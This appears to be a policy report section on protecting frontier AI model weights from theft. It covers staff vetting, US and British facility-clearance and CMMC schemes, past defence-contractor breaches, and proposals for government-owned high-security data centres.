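The name check is the cheapest and least intrusive of the three, but it catches only people whom an agency has already put on a list. A foreign service sending an agent to apply for a job at a lab would presumably choose someone who isn't on one.

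### What existing schemes have found

The United States once required high-risk chemical plants to have staff and visitors screened against the terrorist watchlist. Mitch and colleagues report that the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023. Ten is a respectable result for a cheap search if the suspicions were sound, but a suspected link does not show that an attack was prevented, and the figure does not measure how many dangerous people had no record.

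Port workers need a Transportation Worker Identification Credential, for which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks identity, criminal history and terrorism records. In a 2020 assessment, RAND judged the credential most useful against people the authorities already knew about. That helps at a port, where a known smuggler or extremist may well apply for work. A similar check would help less at an AI lab, because the most likely thief there is a well-paid engineer with no record.

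Schemes like these also fail through administrative lapses. In November 2026 auditors reported that TSA had not enforced its own screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers received badges before their checks were complete, and others kept active badges for months despite disqualifying notices (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). A lab could avoid this fairly easily by having its access system refuse anyone without a current approval.

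Nuclear power stations have the vetting system closest to what a lab would need. Before giving anyone unescorted access to the protected area of an American plant, the operator must check their identity, work history, credit and references, send their fingerprints to the FBI and have them assessed psychologically. People with access then face random drug and alcohol tests and repeat checks every few years, and supervisors and colleagues are trained to notice and report odd behaviour. The operator decides who gets access, under the regulator's rules. Operators also share the results, so someone turned away by one plant can't start at another without its operator knowing about the refusal.

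These checks have missed people. Sharif Mobley worked as a labourer at several American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, and in 2010 Yemen arrested him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. No public evidence suggests that he harmed a plant. He may not have sympathised with al-Qaeda when the operators checked him, in which case the checks worked as designed.

A shared register of this kind would help the labs, because researchers often move between them. But one mistaken entry could shut a researcher out of the whole frontier industry, which has perhaps half a dozen employers, so the register would need an appeals process from the start.

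### Cleared people who leaked

Edward Snowden had held security clearances for years when he copied a huge number of NSA documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. Officials later criticised his 2011 clearance renewal as incomplete. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance and posted intelligence reports in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023.

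As far as is publicly known, neither Snowden nor Teixeira was working with a foreign spy when he took the documents. Snowden objected to mass surveillance, and Teixeira seems to have wanted to impress his friends. Vetting checks for debts, foreign ties, addiction and past crimes, and is much worse at finding a grievance or a need for attention. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of Teixeira's unit knew of up to four suspicious incidents, and that some deliberately withheld what they knew. Reporting those incidents promptly to security would have been more useful than a longer vetting questionnaire.

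These cases alone are not a fair test of vetting, because they leave out would-be spies who withdrew on seeing the form or were turned down by investigators. Still, the rarity of spies limits what any screening can do. Suppose 1,000 people at several labs can reach weights and two of them work for a foreign service. A remarkably good check might flag half of all spies and only 1% of innocent people. It would flag one of the two spies along with about ten innocent people, and it would clear the other spy.

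That is tolerable if a flag leads to a few more questions, and cruel if it leads to dismissal.

### The price in people

Full clearances would harm the labs more than other forms of vetting because they exclude foreigners. The think tank MacroPolo examined authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top-tier researchers who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, so well over half had earned it abroad. The figures are four years old, include university researchers and don't show citizenship. Many of these people have since become US citizens. No public source gives the share of non-citizens among those who can reach a lab's weights.

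The effect of a clearance rule depends heavily on which staff it covers. At a hypothetical lab with 3,000 employees, 40% of them non-citizens, a rule covering everyone would shut out 1,200 people and probably ruin the company. A rule covering only the 150 employees who can reach the weights would affect about 60 people. The lab could move them to other work, which would be a considerable but manageable disruption.

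Waiting for clearances adds another cost. If the lab hires 30 citizens a year into those roles, each costs $1 million a year, and each is half as useful until a clearance arrives after 223 days, the delay costs about $9 million a year. Using the same invented losses from a theft as before, vetting that lowers the yearly chance of theft by half a percentage point is worth $10 million a year to the company and $110 million to the world. The company would barely break even, without counting the 60 people it had to move.

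### Discrimination, privacy and false suspicion

Federal law limits a lab's ability to keep foreigners, or people born in China, away from the weights. Employers can't discriminate by national origin, and they can't turn away refugees or many permanent residents for not being citizens unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. A government vetting scheme could therefore give labs legal cover that they now lack. Other rules affect when labs can run checks. California, for instance, bars employers from asking about criminal history on a first job application. IFP proposes that CISA and DCSA design the screening together. It accepts that this may need exemptions from employment law and cites the nuclear regulator as a precedent.

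Exemptions would remove some of the protection that wrongly suspected people rely on, and scientists born in China have good reason to want that protection. The Justice Department prosecuted Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, under the China Initiative. At the trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information to put Hu on the federal no-fly list. The jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted Hu on every charge in September 2021 (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021). A pass-or-fail search made while Hu was on the list could have failed Hu because of that entry, and the employer would have seen only the result.

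John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked Congress in June 2026 for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", Magnier reports. In a vetting scheme, this could mean asking everyone in a given role the same questions, wherever they were born, and giving a written reason for any refusal, with secret details removed. An employee who is refused should also be able to appeal to someone outside both the lab and the agency that raised the doubt, with a deadline for the decision. The lab should keep paying the employee in the meantime.

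Privacy is another reason to collect little information, and a name check doesn't create a file of personal details as a clearance form does. The form describes a person's debts, relatives and past drug use, which a foreign intelligence service would want for blackmail. In 2015, hackers stole millions of these files from the government.

### Vetting fewer people

The simplest way to reduce all these burdens is to give fewer people access. A lab that kept its weights in enclaves, as the SL5 draft proposes, might need to vet only a few dozen people closely. The list should include administrators who can change permissions, engineers who approve the code that runs inside, technicians who handle the disks, and their counterparts at the cloud provider. The contractors in the Mythos Preview episode would not have been on it, because they reached a running model, not the weights. But a quick name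 check might suit people in their position.

Splitting the checks by role would also keep most foreign staff in their jobs. A lab could seek full clearances for the two or three people who need to read secret warnings, tailored investigations for those with direct access to weights, and name checks for a wider group. This would leave a large gap for research ideas, which people commonly take with them when they change employers, as Toner (2026) points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Vetting everyone who knows such an idea would bring back the rule that shuts out 1,200 people.

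Rules that assume some insider is disloyal, such as requiring a second person's approval, can reduce the risk without judging anyone. If two of a lab's 150 people with access are spies, a person picked at random has a 1 in 75 chance of being one, while the chance that both members of a random pair are spies is about 1 in 11,000. Real pairs are not random, though, and people do favours for colleagues. The employee who scanned Ding's badge told Google that Ding had asked for it. The second approver has to check each request, and labs can test this by occasionally sending one that should be refused.

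## Facility clearances and the defence-industry model

The American government clears companies as well as people. Before a firm can do classified work, it has to disclose its owners, put cleared managers in charge and open its premises to inspectors. About 10,000 companies with some 12,500 sites have accepted these terms. Several proposals for protecting frontier AI would extend the arrangement to AI labs or copy parts of it.

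### How a company gets and keeps a clearance

President George H.W. Bush created the National Industrial Security Program in 1993 so that contractors would follow one set of rules instead of a different set for each agency. The Department of Defense (2020) moved the rules from a manual into a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117. DCSA, the agency that investigates individuals for clearances, enforces the regulation for the Pentagon and more than 30 other agencies.

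A company can't apply for its own facility clearance, according to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, which must need classified information for an official purpose. That purpose is usually a contract, though a sponsor can act while the company is still bidding.

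The company then sends DCSA its incorporation papers, a list of its key managers and a form about its foreign ties, and signs an agreement that lets inspectors in. It must exist under American law, operate on US territory and have a record of honest dealing. Three people need personal clearances: the senior manager, a security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat programme. DCSA may ask others, such as the chair of the board, to get clearances too, or let the board formally exclude them from anything classified. DCSA can also grant an interim clearance while the investigations continue. The government pays for the investigations, and the company pays for its own guards, locks and security staff.

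A facility clearance lets a company access classified information but does not by itself allow the company to store it. Storage requires a separate approval of the rooms and safes, and DCSA must also authorise any computer that will handle classified files. Many cleared companies never seek these approvals because their staff work in government buildings. A cleared company can therefore be a missile factory or a small consultancy that keeps no classified material on its premises.

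Once cleared, a company has to report changes in its ownership and any suspicious approach to its staff. Cleared employees must report their foreign travel. When Leon Ding was an engineer at Google, a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China. A cleared employee who hid a trip this way would be breaking a government rule as well as a company one. According to Jones's *NISPOM in 2026*, the company inspects itself at least once a year, and a senior manager certifies the result to the government in writing. DCSA's inspectors also visit periodically, interview staff and rate the site on a scale from superior to unsatisfactory.

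If inspectors find serious problems, DCSA can invalidate the clearance. The company may then finish its existing classified work if the customer agrees, but it can't win new classified work. A company that can't or won't protect secrets loses the clearance altogether and must return or dispose of its classified material. DCSA can also end a clearance because the company no longer needs it.

The regulation allows companies to pool security in limited cases. A parent company and its subsidiaries on one site can sign an agreement to share security services if DCSA approves. A monitoring centre owned jointly by six rival labs could receive secret warnings only if it were a separate legal entity with its own sponsor and clearance.

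### What foreign owners give up

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) would probably worry an AI lab more than any other part of the process. The company reports on the form, among other things, whether any foreign person holds 5% or more of a class of its shares, whether any director is a foreigner, and how much it owes or earns abroad. If it answers "yes", the application continues, and DCSA considers the country, the size of the stake and the sensitivity of the work before agreeing a remedy with the company.

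| Remedy | Usual situation | What the foreign owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A minority shareholder with no right to appoint a director | Access to classified information, which the board formally rules out |
| Security control agreement | A shareholder with a board seat but no control | The same, and at least one cleared outside director joins the board |
| Special security agreement | An owner in control | A majority on the board, where cleared outside directors outnumber the owner's representatives |
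| Proxy agreement | An owner in control | Its votes, which pass to cleared American citizens |
| Voting trust | An owner in control | Its votes and the legal title to its shares, which pass to cleared American trustees |

Owners under a proxy agreement or a voting trust still collect the profits and have a say in a few fundamental decisions, such as whether to sell, merge or close the business or mortgage its assets. But they can't pick the chief executive or set the strategy, so a controlling owner becomes close to a passive investor.

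A special security agreement is milder, and the British company BAE Systems uses one to control one of the Pentagon's biggest suppliers. The drawback has been delay, because a company with such an agreement traditionally needed a finding that its access to the most sensitive material was in the national interest. For nuclear weapons data, cryptographic material and certain intelligence, a second agency had to agree. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, revised the process so that a company could start on one category while others were pending. Congress has since waived the requirement for many companies with owners in close allies such as Britain and Canada.

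All these remedies apply to votes, board seats and access to information. They are less useful against influence from money a company hasn't received yet. If a lab is counting on a foreign fund for $10 billion towards its next data centre, its managers may listen closely to that fund even if it holds few votes.

### Sensitive but unclassified data

Much of what a spy would want from a defence company is not classified. Drawings, test results and manuals often count as controlled unclassified information, which companies keep on fairly ordinary networks. Since the end of 2017, contracts have required companies to protect it with 110 measures from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. For years a company only had to declare that it complied. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) set up a scheme to verify those declarations.

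| Level | Data | Requirements | Who was meant to check | In force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract details not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year | Yes |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Usually an accredited private assessor, every three years | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | The most valuable unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 | The Pentagon, every three years | No |

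Most of the cost comes from Level 2. The Pentagon expected 35% of defence companies to need an outside assessment at this level and only 2% to qualify for self-assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). PreVeil, which sells compliance software, counts about 80,000 companies in its *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* and puts an assessment at $30,000 to $50,000, so one round would cost $2.4 billion to $4 billion. The Pentagon's estimate was higher, at roughly $105,000 for a small company over three years, because it included preparation and yearly paperwork. It left out the cost of implementing the 110 measures, reasoning that companies were already required to have them in place.

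There were also too few assessors. According to experts cited in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026), the scheme needed thousands of assessment organisations and had around 100. Each existing organisation would have had to complete more than one assessment every working day to assess 80,000 companies in three years.

CMMC self-assessments began in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to follow a year later. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that second phase. The Pentagon's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate of over $7 billion in compliance costs for small businesses. Companies must still protect the data and assess themselves, and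 the Pentagon will carry out some assessments of its own.

A task force had 60 days to propose reforms. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported that its members came from several parts of the Pentagon, the White House and the Small Business Administration, but that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, would not name them. Companies and others submitted more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, as might be expected from those who would have had to pay (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026)). By late October the task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

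The reasons for the suspension mostly don't apply to frontier labs, which could easily afford $105,000, and half a dozen labs would not exhaust the supply of assessors. The timetable is more worrying. The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019, took six years to bring in the easiest phase and stopped the next one eight months later. AI labs can't wait that long for a standard, and they have more lobbying power than a small machine shop.

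### What inspectors and auditors found

Oversight of contractors that hold classified information has been less thorough than the rules suggest. In 2004 GAO studied how DCSA's predecessor had handled 93 security violations at contractors. In nearly three-quarters of them, the agency either hadn't decided whether classified information was compromised or had made a decision that conflicted with its own criteria. A year later GAO reported that the agency didn't systematically collect the information on contractors' foreign business deals that it needed to spot foreign influence. In 2018 GAO reported that the agency had been unable to review about 60% of cleared sites in 2016.

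DCSA has changed its inspection methods since then, so the 60% figure may be out of date. Still, when inspectors skip a site for a year, it relies on its own annual self-inspection, which makes the classified side closer to self-certification than it looks. A scheme covering half a dozen labs would have far fewer sites to visit, and would more likely be limited by a shortage of inspectors who understand how a training cluster works.

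Auditors found that companies often hadn't taken the security measures they had promised for unclassified information. In 2019, the Pentagon's Inspector General examined a small sample of contractors and found weak passwords, missing multifactor login and known flaws left unfixed. Contracting officials had no process for checking companies' networks before awarding contracts.

Companies score themselves against the 110 measures on a scale from −203 to 110, and the scores they report can be far too high. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. The company didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a case that a whistleblower had started.

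MORSECORP is an extreme example, and prosecutors don't bring cases against companies with accurate scores. But contractors themselves seem unsure of their scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that companies doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two surveys with a similar result. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, the companies behind those surveys, sell compliance products or services, so they benefit when contractors feel unready.

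The Cyber AB, the body that accredits CMMC's assessors, told the Pentagon that self-assessment had failed. It has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but the audits and the MORSECORP case support its claim. PreVeil, which wants small companies to keep assessing themselves, concedes that self-assessment doesn't work unless false claims have real consequences. Outside assessment also has a weakness, because the company being assessed pays the assessor.

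### What thieves took

In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers broke into the network of a company that worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. The *Washington Post* reported in June that the hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of data, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that submarines would carry, signals and sensor data, details of submarine cryptographic systems, and a library of information for electronic warfare.

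The hackers took all of this from an unclassified network. Officials told the newspaper that the material, taken together, could count as classified. The company may have broken no rule by storing each file there, because the rules apply to individual documents. AI labs have a similar problem with research notes, which may seem harmless individually but be sensitive together.

Even a link capped at one megabyte a second could have carried the 614 gigabytes in about a week, so a cap that slows the theft of weights gives less protection to smaller collections of research files.

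Other large thefts follow the same pattern. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping military hackers steal data from American defence companies. They claimed to have taken about 630,000 files on Boeing's C-17 transport aircraft. Also in 2016, an intruder entered the network of an Australian aerospace company with about 50 employees and took 30 gigabytes of unclassified data on the F-35 fighter and other weapons. The company had one person managing its IT and had left default passwords on an internet-facing system.

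There seems to be no comparable public case of foreign hackers copying hundreds of gigabytes from a contractor's classified network. Most known losses of classified material through contractors involve insiders. Edward Snowden was working for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton when he took documents from the NSA. Another of its employees, Harold Martin, carried secret files home for about 20 years before the FBI arrested him in 2016. Both worked inside government agencies, so DCSA's inspections of their employer's offices would not have stopped them.

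Isolation probably helps protect classified networks, since a hacker in another country can't simply sign in to a network with no link to the internet. But the difference in thefts doesn't prove that the classified rules work and the unclassified ones don't. Roughly eight times as many companies hold the more sensitive unclassified data as hold facility clearances, so one would expect more thefts from them even if both kinds of network were equally secure. Spies also prefer easy targets, and might have put more effort into classified networks if the unclassified ones had yielded less.

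The public record can't show how often a top intelligence service succeeds in stealing from a well-run classified site, which is the question SL5 depends on. The government has reasons to hide such thefts, and some have never been detected. Isolated networks do get infected, as in 2008, when malware from a USB stick reached the American military's classified systems. Still, the public record suggests that strict isolation stops many remote thefts and leaves insiders as the main known danger.

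### Why the present rules miss commercial weights

Suppose a lab wins a contract to run its model on a secret Pentagon network. It sets up a subsidiary for government work, clears 40 people there and formally excludes the parent company from classified information. DCSA inspects the subsidiary. One copy of the weights sits on an isolated network behind armed guards, while an identical copy stays on the lab's commercial servers. A thief would target the commercial copy, which DCSA has no reason to inspect.

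Under the presidential order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. CMMC has a similar limit because it covers controlled unclassified information, which the Department of War defines as information that the government creates or possesses, or that a company creates or possesses on its behalf. Weights that a lab trains for its own customers fall outside both definitions, however dangerous they are.

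Contracts are also a fragile basis for protection. In its defence law for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI systems, preferably by extending existing schemes such as CMMC. Mahmood (2026) reported in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a House committee, that the law set no deadline and that the Pentagon had not published the framework by April. The framework would cover only labs that do business with the Pentagon. The Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, and Mahmood noted that some frontier labs no longer sold to it. These labs would fall outside the framework, though they would be just as attractive to spies.

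Even a lab that keeps its defence contracts has little to fear from losing its clearance. If it earns $40 billion a year and $200 million of that comes from the Pentagon, the contracts bring in 0.5% of its revenue. Losing a clearance could be fatal for a shipyard that builds submarines, and much of the clearance system's force comes from that kind of dependence on defence work.

Foreign investment is a smaller obstacle to a clearance than location. SoftBank of Japan owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and the state funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Stakes of this size usually call for one of the lighter remedies, which would keep secrets from investors but leave them their votes. A lab controlled by a foreign company would face a harder choice. A clearance covers only premises on US territory, so Google DeepMind's researchers in London would need a different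 arrangement, as would any foreign data centre that runs an American lab's model.

Classifying the weights would also force officials to decide whether the model's answers are classified. Only cleared people with a need to know may receive classified information, and a chatbot has many millions of users without clearances.

Uranium enrichment suggests that this problem can be overcome. Nuclear technology is the main exception to the rule about government information, because American law can make it secret even when a private company invents it. Urenco is a British, Dutch and German company, yet in New Mexico it enriches uranium in centrifuges whose design is classified. It sells the enriched uranium, which is not secret, to ordinary power companies.

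The analogy with uranium enrichment is imperfect because a batch of uranium reveals very little about the centrifuge that made it, while millions of a model's answers can be used to train a fairly good imitation. A facility clearance could protect the weights file without preventing this kind of copying, known as distillation. Urenco also has only a few dozen customers, and they don't expect a response within seconds as a model's users do.

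### A clearance designed for weights

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) makes the most sweeping proposal. Arnold, a political scientist, recommends it despite having written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does. Low-risk models would remain almost free of rules. For intermediate-risk models, the state would enforce secrecy around weights and new algorithms. The most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, would become state secrets, and labs would keep them in data centres that the government audits. The labs' staff would need clearances and continuous security training. A task force of executives, independent scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between tiers, using signs such as a model's ability to plan strategically or to preserve its goals under pressure.

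Making the methods secret is the most doubtful part. It would protect research ideas, which weight security alone doesn't do. But researchers at universities and rival companies know the same ideas, and many of them are foreign nationals who couldn't get a clearance. Officials would have to decide which of thousands of papers a year to suppress, and a mistake could slow American research more than Chinese research. Arnold doesn't estimate how large that harm would be.

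Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, proposes a narrower law. It would let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for every large American developer, whether or not it sells to the military, and require labs to report attempted break-ins by foreign states. This closes the gap that contracts leave, without classifying anything. It would also give the Pentagon regulatory power over companies with which it is bargaining as a customer. After the dispute with Anthropic, a lab might reasonably fear that the Pentagon would fail it on an inspection because of a disagreement over contract terms.

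A workable clearance for weights would probably borrow from both proposals but have a different trigger. A company would need one if it held the weights of a model above some capability threshold, whether or not it had a sponsor or contract. The requirement would have to apply to anyone with a copy of the weights, including cloud providers.

The weights would also need a legal status between commercial secret and state secret. The rules for nuclear power stations already have one, called Safeguards Information, which covers details of a plant's security. Private operators produce this information and it isn't classified, but the law forbids them to share it with anyone who lacks a need to know and a background check. A similar category for weights would let a lab keep foreign engineers whom the government had checked, which full classification would not.

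A clearance could cover only the weight enclaves and the people and suppliers who can alter them. The rest of the company could then hire and publish much as before. Ownership rules could be similarly narrow. A foreign investor could keep its votes on prices and products but would have to give up any power to enter an enclave, appoint the people who run it or cut its security budget.

The scheme would still be awkward to apply to models that serve the public. If a lab runs a model from 20 data centres, inspectors would have to approve 20 enclaves, some of them perhaps abroad. The scheme could begin with unreleased models that a lab uses only internally, as the SL5 draft does. Government secrets often stay classified for 25 years, but few weights will be worth guarding for three, so the scheme's duties could lapse once models of similar ability are widely available.

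Inspections would need to change as well. An inspector who checks locks, visitor logs and training certificates can't tell whether an engineer with administrator rights could copy a file. A clearance for weights should therefore depend partly on the results of attack tests. Davies has made the related complaint that CMMC focuses too much on a company's condition at a single moment. An enclave could continuously report details such as which code it is running and how much data has left, and inspectors could visit when something changed.

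Finally, a lab that fails has to face a penalty it cares about. The options include fines, public disclosure and a ban on training or running models above the threshold until the lab fixes the fault. A ban would be the strongest incentive, so officials might hesitate to use it, much as DCSA might hesitate to revoke the clearance of the only company that can build a particular submarine.

### The British version

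Britain's equivalent is the Facility Security Clearance, which most people in the industry still know by its old name, List X. A company needs one to hold material marked Secret or above on its own premises. As in America, it can't apply for itself and needs a government department or an existing contractor to sponsor it. The company appoints a security controller and makes a board member responsible for security. The weights of a commercial model fall outside this scheme too, unless a government contract brings them in.

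Britain has recently moved in the opposite direction to the United States on unclassified data. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence introduced Defence Cyber Certification, under which outside bodies certify suppliers at one of four levels. The scheme is still too new to have a track record.

Britain also regulates AI companies through their ownership. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of AI work, whether or not the company has a defence contract. Ministers can block the deal or attach conditions, and in other industries they have required that sensitive information be kept from the new owner. Such a condition is similar to a FOCI remedy, but it doesn't depend on the company holding a facility clearance. The power applies only when there is a deal, so a lab that grew without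 any investor crossing the threshold could hold some of the most valuable weights in Europe and have no duty under the act to secure them.

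## Shared and government-owned secure data centres

A company with a facility clearance still has to find a suitable building and protect it. A government could supply the building instead, or several labs could pay for one together and bring their models to it. The site would need shielded rooms, a guard force and unusual chips. These take years to plan, and a lab can't easily add them to the commercial data centres it rents.

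### What takes walls and special chips

Many software protections fail once an attacker has physical access to the machine. Someone left alone with a server for a few minutes can swap a part or remove a disk. Computers also give off faint radio signals and draw power in patterns that may reveal what they are doing, so a spy may not need to enter the building. Architects have to deal with most of these problems before construction begins.

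The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would put machines that hold weights in shielded cabinets inside shielded rooms and filter their power supply. Cables leaving the guarded area would run through hardened, alarmed pipes. Ordinary government rules for secret rooms require such pipes only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires them for encrypted traffic too. Those rules give guards five minutes to answer an alarm if secret material lies in the open, and 15 if it is locked away. A running server can't be locked in a safe, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply, and a remote site would need its own guards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaked signals, except for classified work.

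A spy could also tamper with a chip before it arrives. Under the draft, labs would test a sample of their AI chips on delivery and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. But a backdoor added during manufacturing can bypass every other protection, and the buyer may never find it. The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme vets chip makers for this reason. Private companies can use the programme only when they work for the government, which is one argument for a government-owned site. According to the draft, though, the programme would probably help with only some components.

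Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. In the draft's design, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip. The chip first uses a secret built into its hardware to sign a proof that it is genuine and running approved firmware. It then blocks the host computer's access to its memory, decrypts the weights and does the calculation. It encrypts everything it sends out, even data going only to the next chip.

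Today's commercial chips offer part of this, but their makers don't promise that they will withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also extract data by combining several individually permitted operations. Until better chips exist, data centres need walls and guards to keep attackers from physically probing the chips.

### Nevo's three stages

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study that defined the five security levels, proposed in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the American government should build such a site. The Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would first carry out a feasibility study. They would determine which existing buildings the government could convert, what a new one would require, and who has the legal authority to run the site.

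The government would then pay for small pilot sites that run finished models but don't pretrain them. (Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.) Running a model takes far fewer chips than pretraining one. A two-terabyte model fits on 20 chips if each has about 100 gigabytes of fast memory, although serving many users takes more. Pretraining a frontier model can take tens of thousands of chips. The pilots would test the security technology, train staff and run sensitive work for government clients.

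If the pilots succeeded, the Pentagon or the Department of Energy would lead construction of full SL5 sites, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and run them with industry. The military would handle physical security, and intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence. Nevo argues that no existing site can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top state, and that nobody is likely to build one without government help.

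Starting with a pilot is sensible, because a mistake there is much less serious than one in a full site. But a pilot that only runs models can't show whether researchers could train a new one under the same restrictions, and training is probably the harder problem.

Nevo doesn't say how much of the tens of billions would go to security and how much to chips that labs would have bought anyway. Suppose an ordinary site costs $35 billion and a secure one $40 billion. If labs move in, the extra security costs $5 billion. Using the same invented loss of $22 billion per theft as before, that security pays for itself if it has at least a 23% chance of preventing a theft from any of those labs over the site's life. If labs stay away, the government has spent $40 billion on a site they don't use. A government should therefore get firm commitments from labs before the last stage.

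### An emergency site

A lab may not know how dangerous a model is until training ends. Nevo suggests that the pilots could also serve as emergency sites for models that turn out to need much stronger protection. Such a site would suit a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected companies because of its hacking ability.

To move such a model, the lab would copy the weights to encrypted disks and send them to the site under guard. Once the model ran there, the lab would have to find and destroy every other copy, including backups, copies at cloud providers and snapshots saved during training. If it missed one, the move could be pointless. The approved companies could use the model through a low-bandwidth link. If 40 companies shared one megabyte a second, each would get about 6,000 tokens a second, which is enough for a good deal of work.

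Moving a model to an emergency site can't undo an earlier theft. A state that was already in the lab's network could have copied the weights on the day training ended, or a late snapshot a week before. An emergency site is therefore useful only if it can take a model within days, so the contracts must be signed and the chips available in advance. Government clients could use the chips until a lab needs them.

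Different labs also use different chips. Google trains and runs its models on chips it designs, so engineers might need weeks to get a Google model running at a site full of Nvidia hardware. A lab could find such problems in advance by rehearsing the move with an old model.

### Laboratories and classified clouds

The United States already has three kinds of arrangement that resemble parts of this plan.

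| Precedent | Who gets access | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | Cleared staff for secret work; outside scientists for open research | Billions of dollars a year for each large weapons laboratory | Decades to build the institutions; months or years to add a computer |
| Classified clouds | Cleared staff of the agencies and the provider | $600 million for the CIA's first contract with Amazon | Contract in 2013, service in 2014 |
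| OpenAI's models at Los Alamos | Researchers at three weapons laboratories | Not public | Seven months, on an existing computer |

At a national laboratory, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a contractor such as a university or an engineering company hires the staff and runs the laboratory. Nevo's model for the full sites is the same arrangement, which gives the government control of the premises and lets people who understand the work manage it.

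Government ownership doesn't guarantee good security. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee that the government owns and a contractor runs. They reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium and painted slogans on it. Some cameras were broken, and guards had grown used to false alarms. In 2006, police answering a drugs call found classified papers from Los Alamos in the home of a contractor's employee.

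*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that if AI companies' models were placed at the weapons laboratories, officials could mistake an attempt to steal one for reconnaissance of nuclear systems. Fear of a severe response might deter some thieves, but such a mistake could also turn ordinary espionage into a nuclear crisis, a danger that a separate site would avoid.

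Commercial companies run classified clouds that many agencies share. Amazon's first classified cloud for the CIA had no connection to the internet. In 2020 the CIA awarded five companies a successor contract reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, opened a cloud with Amazon for secret data about nuclear weapons. According to NNSA (2026), organisations can use common tools there while keeping the boundaries between them.

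Companies have already put frontier models in such data centres. In 2024 Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for intelligence agencies after about 18 months of work. OpenAI's deployment at Los Alamos was faster. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported the agreement on 30 January 2025, and by 28 August the o3 model was running on the Venado supercomputer, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

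Those seven months are a poor guide to how fast anyone could build a secure site, because Venado dated from 2024 and, as NNSA (2025) notes, the plan had always been to move it to a classified network. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined CPU-GPU processors, enough to run large models but far too few to pretrain a frontier one. The move also did little to protect o3 from theft, because OpenAI was serving the same model to the public from commercial data centres.

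### What governments had started by late 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later, the federal standards agency NIST published a first draft, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). It covers the computers and the data on them, but leaves to a separate initiative most of what would distinguish an SL5 site: the fence, building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff.

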